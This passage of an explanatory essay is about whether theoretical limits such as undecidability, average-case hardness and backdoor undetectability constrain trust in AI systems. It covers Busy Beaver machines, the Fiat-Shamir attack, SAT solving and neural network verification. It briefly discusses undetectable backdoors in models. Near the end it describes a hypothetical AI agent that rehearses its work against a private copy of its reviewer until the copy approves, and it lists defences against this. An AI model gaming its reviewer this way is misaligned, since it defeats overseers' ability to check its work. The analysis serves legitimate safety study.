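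These defeats are good evidence that a system can be excellent on its usual workload and still lose almost every time to someone who looks for its mistakes. They are weaker evidence about hardness. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go, under one version of the rules, is hard in the worst case as the board grows, but KataGo's losses weren't caused by positions too hard for any program to judge, since human experts understood them. Computational hardness becomes a security problem in its own right only if no efficient program can avoid the failures, and proving that requires a different kind of theorem.

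### Average-case hardness

Turing's theorem provides, for every algorithm, an input on which it fails. Cryptographers need a statement with the quantifiers in the opposite order:

> There is a distribution of inputs on which every fast algorithm nearly always fails.

The standard example is factoring. A computer can multiply two random 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a feasible time.

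A statement of this form supports much stronger conclusions than a diagonal construction. The program `contrary` defeats one tester, but if the assumption is correct, a product of random primes defeats every fast algorithm, including those nobody has written yet. Whoever produces the number doesn't need to know anything about the system that will receive it. Retraining the system doesn't help, and a system that abstained instead of erring would have to abstain nearly every time. Diagonal inputs have played a smaller part in security, although researchers have used one to attack a standard proof system.

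However, nobody has proved such a statement for factoring or any other problem in NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough, because the hard inputs might be so rare that no one could produce them. Diagonal constructions don't depend on an unproved assumption of this kind.

For one family of problems, those about lattices, worst-case hardness does imply average-case hardness. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a grid point close to the origin. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that an algorithm able to solve random instances of one lattice problem could also solve every instance of a related one. So if the related problem is hard on even a few inputs, the first problem is hard on almost all of its own. No one knows of such a link for NP-hard problems.

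An average-case hardness result limits an AI system only if the system's task includes inputs from the distribution the result covers. Being unable to factor products of large random primes doesn't make a chatbot less reliable at translating letters.

### Tasks on which robustness is hard to learn

Researchers have constructed tasks of this kind for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In this research, a classifier is robust if it still gives the right answer after someone makes a small change to the input. Neural networks often misclassify photographs changed in this way, even though people still recognize them easily.

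In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) asked whether the obstacle is a lack of data or of computing power. They first proved that, for a broad set of tasks, a learner with unlimited time can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples whenever one exists, so a lack of data isn't the obstacle on those tasks.

They then constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists but is hard to find. A fast algorithm can learn a simple rule that classifies ordinary inputs correctly by adding up weighted features and comparing the total with a threshold. This rule isn't robust, and no fast algorithm that relies only on estimated averages over the data can learn a classifier that is. Idealized versions of most standard training methods rely on such averages.

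That restriction left open whether some other kind of algorithm might succeed. In a second paper from 2018, the three authors and Yin Tat Lee replaced the restriction with a cryptographic assumption, that factoring is hard. If it holds, no fast learner of any kind can find a robust classifier for their new task. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, constructed further tasks from other assumptions. One construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. The three researchers also proved a converse, that any task of this type would yield a one-way function. If no one-way functions existed, fast learners could therefore find robust classifiers for these tasks.

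These results show that a single task is hard for all fast learners, so they avoid the main weakness of the diagonal argument. But researchers designed the tasks to be hard, and no one has proved that recognizing photographs is like them. Experiments leave the question open. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reported that the best classifiers for a standard set of small pictures were right on almost 100% of ordinary pictures. With their own improvements, accuracy on pictures altered to fool the classifiers was about 74%. They predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, and estimated that human accuracy would too, because some of the alterations change what the picture shows. The gap between 74% and 90% could equally come from computational hardness or too little training.

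Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, models can have flaws that no efficient test can find. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko ruled out one form of this protection for flaws that enter only through the labels on training data. He proved that a defender with the model and enough labeled examples can reconstruct what triggers such a flaw, which is different from detecting an unknown flaw.

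### The standing of cryptographic assumptions in December 2026

Several of these theorems depend on unproved cryptographic assumptions, and AI systems have recently weakened some assumptions of that kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

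On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal version of Claude found. Three support the security of lattice systems, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The fourth gives a quantum algorithm for *structured* lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. Two US standards meant to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices.

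CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who received the papers in advance, explained the effect. A structured lattice consists of several components of size n. If the number of components stays fixed, the new algorithm takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. Both standards use n = 256. With logarithms to base 2, a factor of 1 gives $256^{\log_2 256} = 2^{64}$ steps, which doesn't look prohibitive, but a factor of 16 gives $2^{1024}$. CIRG estimated that the algorithm would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even for the smallest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible.

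The algorithm does change how quickly security grows with n. If an attack takes exponential time, doubling n doubles the exponent of its running time. Under the new formula, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent by only about 27%. The stronger versions of the two standards add components instead of increasing n, which stays at 256.

Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that the structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and warned that constants like these often improve. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now. These positions are compatible because Aaronson was discussing the assumption as theorists state it, for arbitrarily large n, and Ryan was discussing the sizes in use. A theorem that assumes structured lattices are hard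 for quantum computers can no longer rely on that assumption, but software that uses those lattices is about as safe as before.

Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. CIRG also mentions a separate result, derived from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that lets ordinary computers attack structured lattices in slightly less than exponential time.

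A second disclosure concerns cryptography that already protects the internet. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant methods. US agencies added that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some deployed systems while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding the methods. They say the weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

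They did not name the systems. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), inferred that ordinary computers can probably break or seriously weaken 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very widely used. He thought RSA, which relies on factoring, might still serve as a stopgap. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. No one has confirmed either account, so it is uncertain whether factoring is as hard as people believed. The second paper by Bubeck and his colleagues assumes that factoring is hard.

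If factoring turned out to be easy, that paper's theorem would lose its support, but the results that need only some one-way function would still stand. Undermining those would require breaking every candidate, and the disclosed results are far from doing that. The evidence for any candidate is a record of failed attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) likewise argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography. AI makes those attempts more numerous and more skillful, so a problem that survives them deserves more confidence than it did a few years ago.

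### How many flaws attackers exploit

An attacker who could exploit a failure may not bother to, and software offers some evidence of how often attackers exploit the flaws available to them. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had entered the public record that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

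So attackers use only about one in seventy flaws, even after someone has found and recorded them, which counts against treating every possible failure as an impending attack. But the number of recorded flaws doubled while that share held steady, so attackers used roughly 1,400 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The 2026 figure may also rise, since attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn. And the share doesn't measure damage, because a single flaw in a popular program can expose millions of machines.

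These figures describe software in general, where a patch usually fixes a flaw once someone reports it. Patching is less reliable for AI models. Wang and colleagues published KataGo's weakness in 2022, and two years later new opponents still beat every repaired version that Tseng and colleagues tested.

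## Whether self-referential counterexamples occur in real use

KataGo lost from positions that any two players could reach. The inputs that defeat Turing's tester, or Panigrahy and Sharan's trusted assistant, are stranger because each one refers to the system it defeats. People who disagree about whether the theorems limit real AI systems disagree first about whether such inputs ever occur outside a proof.

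### What a diagonal counterexample needs

The program `contrary` does the opposite of what a tester predicts about it, so it has to get the prediction before it acts. In Turing's proof, it contains a full copy of the tester and runs it. `Gödel_program` contains a procedure that checks records of the assistant's runs. In both cases, somebody who has the system's code builds the program around that code.

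An engineer's script for renaming photographs doesn't refer to the AI assistant that checks it. Whether the script hangs depends on its loops and the files in the folder, not on what the assistant predicts, though that prediction may still be wrong.

Putting a literal copy of a large language model in a counterexample is also impractical. If a model has a trillion one-byte parameters, any program that contains it is at least a terabyte long. If such a model can read a million tokens at once, that is only about four megabytes of text, so it couldn't read its own counterexample.

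But a program can call the assistant over the internet with one line of code. In Turing's version, the copy inside `contrary` goes out of date when developers retrain the assistant. A call to the service reaches the current version, so the same few lines contradict that one too.

So anyone who wants a counterexample can easily write one. Theorists have also tried to count how often hard programs come up when nobody is trying to write one.

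### Counting the hard programs

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) explain in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that the quick halting test for one abstract machine works on nearly all of the machine's programs for a reason that has little to do with understanding them.

Their programs run on Turing machines. Such a machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of n states. For each state and symbol, the program specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state, which may be "halt". In this version, the tape has a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves left from the first cell, it falls off and the computation stops.

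When a randomly chosen program enters a state for the first time, nothing in the run so far depends on that state's rules. Among all the programs that share the same history, exactly half move left next and half move right. Until the machine returns to an earlier state, the head is therefore equally likely to move left or right at each step. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a random walk eventually reaches the edge with probability 1. Half of all programs fall off on their first move. About 92% of these walks reach the edge within 100 steps, and about 99% within 10,000. Larger machines take longer to return to an earlier state, so the share that fall off before doing so tends to 100%.

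The test runs the program for at most n steps and checks whether the head falls off the tape, or the machine halts, before any state repeats. Machines very rarely halt this early, so the head fell off in nearly all the programs the test settles. Hamkins and Miasnikov count these programs as not halting. Counting them as halting would change the right answer for almost every program, but the test would work equally well.

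The argument fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, because such a tape has no edge. For machines with these tapes, Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that about 13.5% of programs are easy to decide, because they have no rule leading to "halt". When Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen surveyed the subject in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (2015), it was still an open question whether some other method settles nearly all programs for two-way tapes.

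Even on the one-way tape, the exceptions disappear slowly. By the random-walk reasoning, the test leaves roughly 3% of programs unsettled when the machines have a million states, and halving that share takes sixteen times as many states. No test can do very much better. *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (Astor, 2014) reports Alexander Rybalov's proof that, for every type of Turing machine, the halting problem remains undecidable if the exceptions have to shrink exponentially fast.

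The programs that a halting test leaves unsettled can be rare, but if the test never errs, they cannot be as rare as one in $2^n$ of the $n$-state programs at every size $n$. Adding 995 states that a five-state program never enters doesn't change its behavior, whatever rules those states have. The program therefore has many equivalent copies among the thousand-state programs, making up about one in $10^{36}$ of the total. If the test left only one in $2^{1000}$ unsettled, or about one in $10^{301}$, it would have to settle at least one of the copies, and that answer would apply to the original. The same comparison works for a program of any size once enough states are added, so such a test would let anyone decide halting for every program by adding states and trying all the copies, which Turing proved impossible.

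The choice of programming language can raise or lower the proportion of programs for which halting is hard to decide. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) describes a made-up language, SpaciousC++, in which a program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text is spaces and halts immediately if not. Anything that can be written in C++ can also be written in SpaciousC++, yet checking for the spaces is enough to decide halting for nearly all programs. Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result". Real languages have a milder form of the anomaly. Almost every string fails to compile, so if uncompilable text counts as a program that does nothing, halting is easy to decide for almost every program.

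Valmari also describes languages with the opposite property. If a program can carry arbitrary raw data after its code, every tester fails to settle a fixed share of programs, greater than zero, once the programs are long enough. The theorem doesn't give the size of that share, and C++ doesn't quite meet the condition, because its text strings need extra characters to represent a quotation mark. Bienvenu and colleagues obtain similar negative results for any language into which programs from every other language can be translated with only a fixed increase in length. In such a language, the share of programs that halt never converges to a limit as the programs get longer.

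Astor proves that the proportion means little by itself. If an algorithm can solve a problem on some infinite, listable set of inputs, one can relabel the inputs so that this set makes up almost all of them. Astor says the relabeling is usually highly artificial, but Turing machines with random rules aren't a natural sample of software either, because people write programs to do something and usually want them to finish. A company therefore can't use theorems about "most programs" to determine whether its assistant will cope.

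### Hard programs that nobody designed

Examining every program of a given size is a better way to find out whether hard programs must look contrived. Mathematicians have been doing this since 1962, when Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game. In the version relevant here, the goal is to find S(n), the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether an n-state machine halts on that tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. Therefore, no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, but people can try to work out individual values.

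The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó thought finding the fourth was hopeless, and in 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved its value, predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that an online collaboration proved in 2024 that the fifth is 47,176,870. Hundreds of people took part, most without an academic post.

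After setting aside redundant variants, they had 181,385,789 machines to classify. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which determines whether the machines in a large family halt. Most work by finding a set of configurations that includes every one the machine will reach and none in which it halts. The deciders handled all but 13 machines, about one in 14 million, and each of those needed its own proof. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps before it settles into an endless loop, so nobody could have found the loop just by running the machine. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines.

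Nobody had designed these machines to be difficult. They were simply on the list. With five states, general methods plus 13 special arguments were enough, which supports the view that undecidability need not obstruct work on particular programs. With six states, the list contains machines that no one can yet settle. The best known is Antihydra, which Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, describes. Its behavior amounts to this:

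```
x, odd, even = 8, 0, 0
while odd <= 2 * even:
    if x % 2 == 0:            # x is even
        x = 3 * x // 2
        even += 1
    else:                     # x is odd
        x = (3 * x - 1) // 2
        odd += 1
```

Starting from 8, x becomes 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The program counts how often x is odd and how often it is even, and stops if the odd count ever exceeds twice the even count. Researchers have followed it for more than 270 billion steps, and the two counts remain nearly equal. If each step were a fair coin toss between odd and even, the chance that the program would ever stop after that point would be less than one in $10^{20{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. But the steps aren't random, and nobody knows how to prove that the program runs forever. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a question about a similar rule that has been open since 1937.

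The program Antihydra contains no tester and refers to nothing. It would look ordinary in a student's homework, so hard cases are not always contrived. How far it limits trust in an AI system depends on the kind of trust at stake. An assistant trusted never to be wrong would have to abstain, at least until someone finds a proof, but one trusted for its low error rate could answer "runs forever" and would almost certainly be right.

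Turing's theorem also doesn't imply that Antihydra will stay unsolved. The number of undecided six-state machines fell from the 1,618 that Brubaker counted to fewer than 1,000 by August 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the researchers who study these machines. The pace rose in September, largely because of AI solvers, according to that month's *TMBR* (2026).

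People can design larger machines to encode famous problems. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number greater than 2 isn't the sum of two primes. Google DeepMind reduced this to 21 states in October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*. The same list includes a machine, described in 1965, that halts only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Nobody knew whether it would halt until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem almost thirty years later, which showed that the machine runs forever.

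Standard mathematics can't settle how some machines behave. Nearly all mathematicians work within a set theory called ZFC, or could if they had to. One can build a machine that goes through every possible proof in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. Suppose this machine has 230 states, and suppose ZFC could prove that S(230) equals some number N. ZFC could also prove that the machine is still running after N steps. It could then prove that the machine never halts, and so that ZFC contains no contradiction. But Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove the value of S(230).

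Elliot Glazer found such a 230-state machine with ChatGPT's help in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, describes it as one of a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements on the machine of about 8,000 states that he and Adam Yedidia found in 2016. Two days after Glazer's result, Vladimir Reshetnikov reduced the number to 215, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. As recently as August 2025, the record was 432. The true threshold is between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20, and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he wonders whether it might be about seven.

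The record machines are weaker evidence than Antihydra that hard cases arise naturally, because people built them to search for contradictions in one particular theory. That makes them closely related to Gödel's self-referential sentence. Some systems can also get them right. A system with one stronger axiom can prove that the 215-state machine runs forever, and a system that guesses so is right if ZFC is consistent. The shrinking numbers do suggest that unprovable behavior doesn't require a large or elaborate program. If Aaronson is right, seven states are enough.

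### The attack on Fiat-Shamir

Cryptographers have also argued about contrived counterexamples. Their argument concerns the Fiat-Shamir transformation, which lets a computer prove to strangers that it performed a calculation correctly. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, run slowly, so they leave most calculations to outside computers and require such a proof with each result.

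Checking every step would defeat the purpose, so the verifier inspects a few at random. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* compares this to a professor who grades 10 of a student's 100 homework problems. The student locks each answer in a box before the professor picks the ten, so he can't change it later. A student with 50 wrong answers has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of passing. If he knew the ten problems beforehand, he could get the other 90 wrong and pass every time.

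This works only if everyone trusts the professor to choose at random. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the professor's choice with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that looks random. The student hashes his locked answers, and the result determines which problems he must reveal. He can't adjust an answer to suit the selection, because any change produces a new hash and therefore a new selection. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, so the student no longer needs a professor.

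In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the Fiat-Shamir method secure on the assumption that the hash function is a source of pure randomness. A real hash function is a fixed piece of code that anyone can run. In the early 2000s researchers exploited this to construct proof systems that became insecure under Fiat-Shamir with any hash function. They had designed these systems to fail. The cryptographer Ran Canetti said that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way", and programmers kept using Fiat-Shamir.

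Then Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, broke a standard system. The system builds on GKR, a widely studied protocol for proving that a given program produces a given output on a secret input. The prover first hashes the program, and further hashes determine which steps of the program's run the verifier will inspect.

The attacker writes a program that includes the code of the hash function. A program can hardly contain its own hash, because inserting the hash would change the program, so the attacker supplies the hash as the secret input. The program uses it to calculate which steps the verifier will inspect, then arranges its internal workings so that those steps pass. The verifier then accepts an output that the program never produced.

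Like Turing's construction, this attack has a counterexample for every system, because the attacker can copy the code of whichever hash function the designers choose into a new program. Khovratovich and colleagues also show how to hide the attack in a program that does a legitimate job. A grading program altered in this way gives the same grades as before, but a student with wrong answers can use it to "prove" that the program marked them correct. Whether the proof can be trusted therefore depends on how the program is written as well as on what it computes.

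The researchers warned Polyhedra, a company that sells a version of the proof system, and it quickly issued a patch. A month later Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev found another defense. Both fixes require the program under inspection to be less complex than the hash function, so that it can't compute the verifier's choices. Unlike `contrary`, such a program can't run its judge, so it can't tailor its behavior to the judge's decision. But some applications need to prove things about more complex programs, and Ron Rothblum, one of the three researchers, cautioned that other attacks may exist.

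Experts disagree about how much the attack matters. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the situations it covers "still highly contrived" and doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, though he thinks it rules out any general proof that Fiat-Shamir is secure. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist, doubts that anyone would choose a program containing the malicious part, since honest programs would probably be more efficient. He worries more about ordinary bugs. Canetti replies that programmers often adapt code for different systems and that complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might slip the malicious part in unnoticed. Yogev believes someone could easily use the attack to steal money.

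None of them expects such a program to appear by accident. They disagree about how hard it would be for someone to plant one, which depends on who writes the code and who reads it. Schneier and Thaler have a good case when the parties choose their programs carefully. Canetti's concern seems better founded when a verifier accepts programs from strangers and money depends on its verdict, because people then have a reason to contrive a counterexample. The history also weakens the defense that these counterexamples are contrived. This was true of the known ones for some twenty years, but it gave no assurance that the next one would be contrived too.

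### AI systems that judge copies of themselves

Some parts of a self-referential counterexample are easy to set up with AI systems. For example, a company can have a model write software that calls that same model, then ask the model to review the software.

The proofs need a program that obtains the assistant's verdict on itself and then does the opposite, so a call to the assistant isn't enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose a script sends each incoming email to the assistant for a summary, and an engineer asks the assistant whether the script will hang. The script never requests a verdict on itself. A loop that revises a draft until the assistant approves it comes a little closer, because the assistant has to predict its own later judgments to say whether the loop will end. That may be difficult, but the loop doesn't react to the prediction, so a correct answer exists and the assistant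 is free to give it.

An engineer could write one without meaning to. Imagine a cautious colleague who wants every script to check itself before it starts:

```
if assistant_predicts_hang(this_file):
    exit()
serve_requests()        # runs until someone switches it off
```

If the assistant predicts that the script will run forever, the script exits at once. If it predicts that the script will stop, the script starts the server and runs indefinitely. The prediction is wrong either way. This is `contrary`, built from a safety check and an ordinary web server. The harm is slight, and the engineer can avoid it by asking about `serve_requests` alone. But the example shows that someone with no malice and no knowledge of logic can create this structure by writing a program that asks the assistant for a prediction about the program itself.

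The Fiat-Shamir attack points to a more serious use of self-reference. Its program uses a copy of the hash function to work out what the verifier will check, and then passes the check rather than contradicting the verifier. An AI agent could do much the same to a reviewing model if it had access to a copy of the reviewer. It could privately test versions of its work until the copy approved one, and submit only that version. When the agent and the reviewer are the same model, the agent already has such a copy.

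Arnon and Yogev's remedy is hard to apply here because it requires the program under inspection to be simpler than whatever judges it. A developer who saves money by having a small model check a large model's work does the opposite, and the large model may well be able to predict the small one. The developer can instead keep the reviewer's instructions secret, limit how often the agent may submit work, or use a reviewer the agent cannot access. These measures make it harder, but not impossible, for the agent to rehearse against the reviewer.

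The Fiat-Shamir attack is also the best-documented example in working software of what the proofs describe, and it took three experts to build. For AI systems, the self-checking script and the rehearsing agent are hypothetical, and Panigrahy and Sharan present self-referential calls as a future possibility, not a cause of past failures. On present evidence, diagonal inputs are a negligible part of an ordinary workload. They deserve attention where outsiders can submit programs to an AI judge, can consult that judge themselves, and would benefit from its approval.

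## How problems that are hard in theory behave in practice

Ordinary workloads seldom contain self-referential programs, but they contain many problems that are hard in the worst case. Chip designers solve satisfiability problems every day, and engineers try to prove that neural networks are safe. Both problems are NP-hard. Mathematicians search for proofs, which is an undecidable problem. For all three, we can compare practical results with the theory.

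### Satisfiability

A satisfiability solver looks for a setting of true-or-false variables that makes every clause of a formula true. When Vardi was a graduate student, people avoided the problem. By 2010, he wrote, solvers were routinely handling industrial formulas with over a million variables. A formula with a million variables has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, a number with 301,030 digits. Yet there were formulas with only a few hundred variables that no solver of the time could handle.

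*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* traces the breakthrough to a method called clause learning, which spread around the year 2000. Suppose a formula includes these three clauses among many others:

```
not a   or   not d   or   e
not a   or   not e   or   f
not d   or   not e   or   not f
```

The solver guesses that a is true, then guesses values for 20 unrelated variables, then guesses that d is true. The first clause now forces e to be true and the second forces f to be true, which makes the third clause false. An older solver would undo its guess about d and continue. Each time it changed one of the 20 unrelated variables, it might set d to true again and reach the same conflict, up to $2^{20}$ (about a million) times. A clause-learning solver traces the conflict back to a and d and adds the clause "not a or not d" to the formula. After that, whenever a is true, the solver immediately sets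 d to false.

When researchers ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers, they found that better algorithms had helped more than faster computers.

Clause learning stops working on random formulas near a certain ratio of clauses to variables. Suppose each clause joins three randomly chosen variables, each negated or not by a coin toss. Any given setting of the variables satisfies one such clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has on average $2^n(7/8)^m$ satisfying settings. Above about 5.2 clauses per variable, that average shrinks toward zero as n grows, and nearly every formula is unsatisfiable. In experiments, the switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas comes a little earlier, at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Well below that ratio, a solver soon finds one of many solutions, and far above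 it, the solver reaches contradictions after a few guesses. Near the switch, a solver that must also be able to prove that no solution exists has to search much further, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

A 1988 theorem by Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi establishes average-case hardness for one family of algorithms. They proved that nearly every random formula with, say, six clauses per variable is unsatisfiable but has no short proof of that by resolution, a rule that combines two clauses into a new one. A clause-learning solver's run amounts to a resolution proof, so a solver that relies on clause learning alone needs exponential time on nearly all of these formulas. This result depends on no unproved assumption, so it holds whether or not P equals NP.

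How well a quick test works on "random" formulas depends on how they are drawn. The test that Gilman and colleagues described, which looks for eight particular clauses, settles nearly all formulas under one way of drawing them. But if we instead draw 1,281 clauses over 300 variables, the chance that all eight appear is less than one in $10^{35}$.

Industrial formulas don't resemble these random ones, but there is no accepted account of what makes them easy. Their size doesn't explain it. Factoring a product of two 300-digit primes is still infeasible, yet we can write it as a formula with a few million variables, about as many as some that solvers handle routinely. A popular suggestion is that industrial formulas are easy because their variables fall into loosely connected clusters, but Mull, Fremont and Seshia proved in 2016 that random formulas with such clusters can still require exponentially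 long resolution proofs. Vardi wrote in 2010 that "we have no good theory to explain this phenomenon", and *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* still calls for a better understanding of how a solver's parts interact. Some programs predict which solver will be fastest on a new formula, but they learn this from past runs, so their predictions are useful for formulas that resemble earlier ones and come with no guarantee for a new kind.

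A solver's failures are also tolerable, because it usually fails by running out of time. Anyone can check a solution it reports by substituting the values. Early solvers' reports that no solution exists were hard to check, but since the 2010s solvers have been able to produce compact proofs that a separate, formally verified program can check. One such proof, which settled a long-open question about Pythagorean triples, takes up 200 terabytes. That is too long for a person to read, but a computer can check every step.

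A solver combined with a proof checker can be correct every time it answers an NP-hard problem, but its users give up the guarantee of always getting an answer.

### What it means to verify a neural network

A neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions might take five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two planes and return a score for each of five possible turns. An engineer might want a proof that the network never recommends a sharp left when those numbers are within a certain range. A verifier receives a network, constraints on its input and constraints on its output. It must determine whether at least one input that meets the input constraints produces an output that meets the output constraints. If the output constraints describe the unsafe outputs, an answer of "no" proves that the network never produces them for the inputs in question.

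Most research on the question concerns ReLU networks. Each node calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that verifying these networks is NP-hard, by repairing an earlier proof. The idea is to build a network that evaluates a 3-SAT formula, using two kinds of block:

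```
def relu(v):
    return max(0, v)

def clause(a, b, c):      # 1 if any input is 1, 0 if all are 0
    return 1 - relu(1 - a - b - c)

def exact(x):             # 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1
    return relu(0.5 - x) + relu(x - 0.5) - 0.5
```

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and uses 1 − x for "not x". It feeds the three terms of each clause into a `clause` block and adds up the blocks' outputs. The total equals the number of clauses exactly when the inputs satisfy every clause.

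The `exact` block is needed because a network also accepts fractions. If x is 0.5, then "not x" is 0.5 too. A clause that repeats x three times gives 1 − relu(1 − 1.5), which is 1, and so does a clause that repeats "not x" three times. The network would then count a contradiction as satisfied. The original proof had a block meant to exclude fractions, but it let some through. With the corrected block, the formula has a solution exactly when the total can reach the number of clauses while every `exact` block outputs 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could check this, so it would also be a fast satisfiability solver. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the verification problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer.

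The difficulty comes from the ReLU nodes. Once we decide for each node whether its sum is positive, everything the network calculates is linear, and a polynomial-time method can settle the question. But a network with 300 ReLU nodes has $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of these decisions.

### Complete search and fast approximation

A verifier can avoid this search by calculating limits on each node's output and passing them from layer to layer, but the resulting limits can be looser than necessary. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates their sum and their difference, and the next adds them together. The output is $2x_1$, so it never exceeds 2. But the sum and the difference can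 each reach 2, so a verifier that uses only those limits calculates an upper limit of 4.

If the engineer needs a proof that the output never exceeds 3, this verifier has to return "unknown". It can then halve each input's range and repeat the calculation on each of the four combinations. The limit is 3 or less in all four, which completes the proof.

A *complete* verifier keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time. Halving the ranges of two inputs gives four cases, but doing this for all 3,072 numbers that describe a small color picture would give $2^{3072}$ cases, so verifiers choose carefully what to split. An *incomplete* verifier stops after the fast calculation. Its approximations are conservative, so any safety property it confirms is true, though it may fail to confirm some that are true.

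Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much better the fast calculation could get. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the tightest limits that methods of the usual kind could achieve, and these were only slightly better than existing ones. The smallest change to a picture with which an attack fooled the network was typically 1.5 to 5 times the largest change the verifier could prove harmless. For changes between these sizes, neither the attack nor the fast verifier shows whether the network is safe.

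### From 300 neurons to millions

In 2017 the verifier Reluplex could take several hours to answer one question about a network with 300 neurons. Its developers tested it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where some questions took days and others were never answered. The same networks are still part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that each tool had 116 seconds per question in 2025. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (adjustable weights) to 138 million.

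| Network in VNN-COMP 2025 | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
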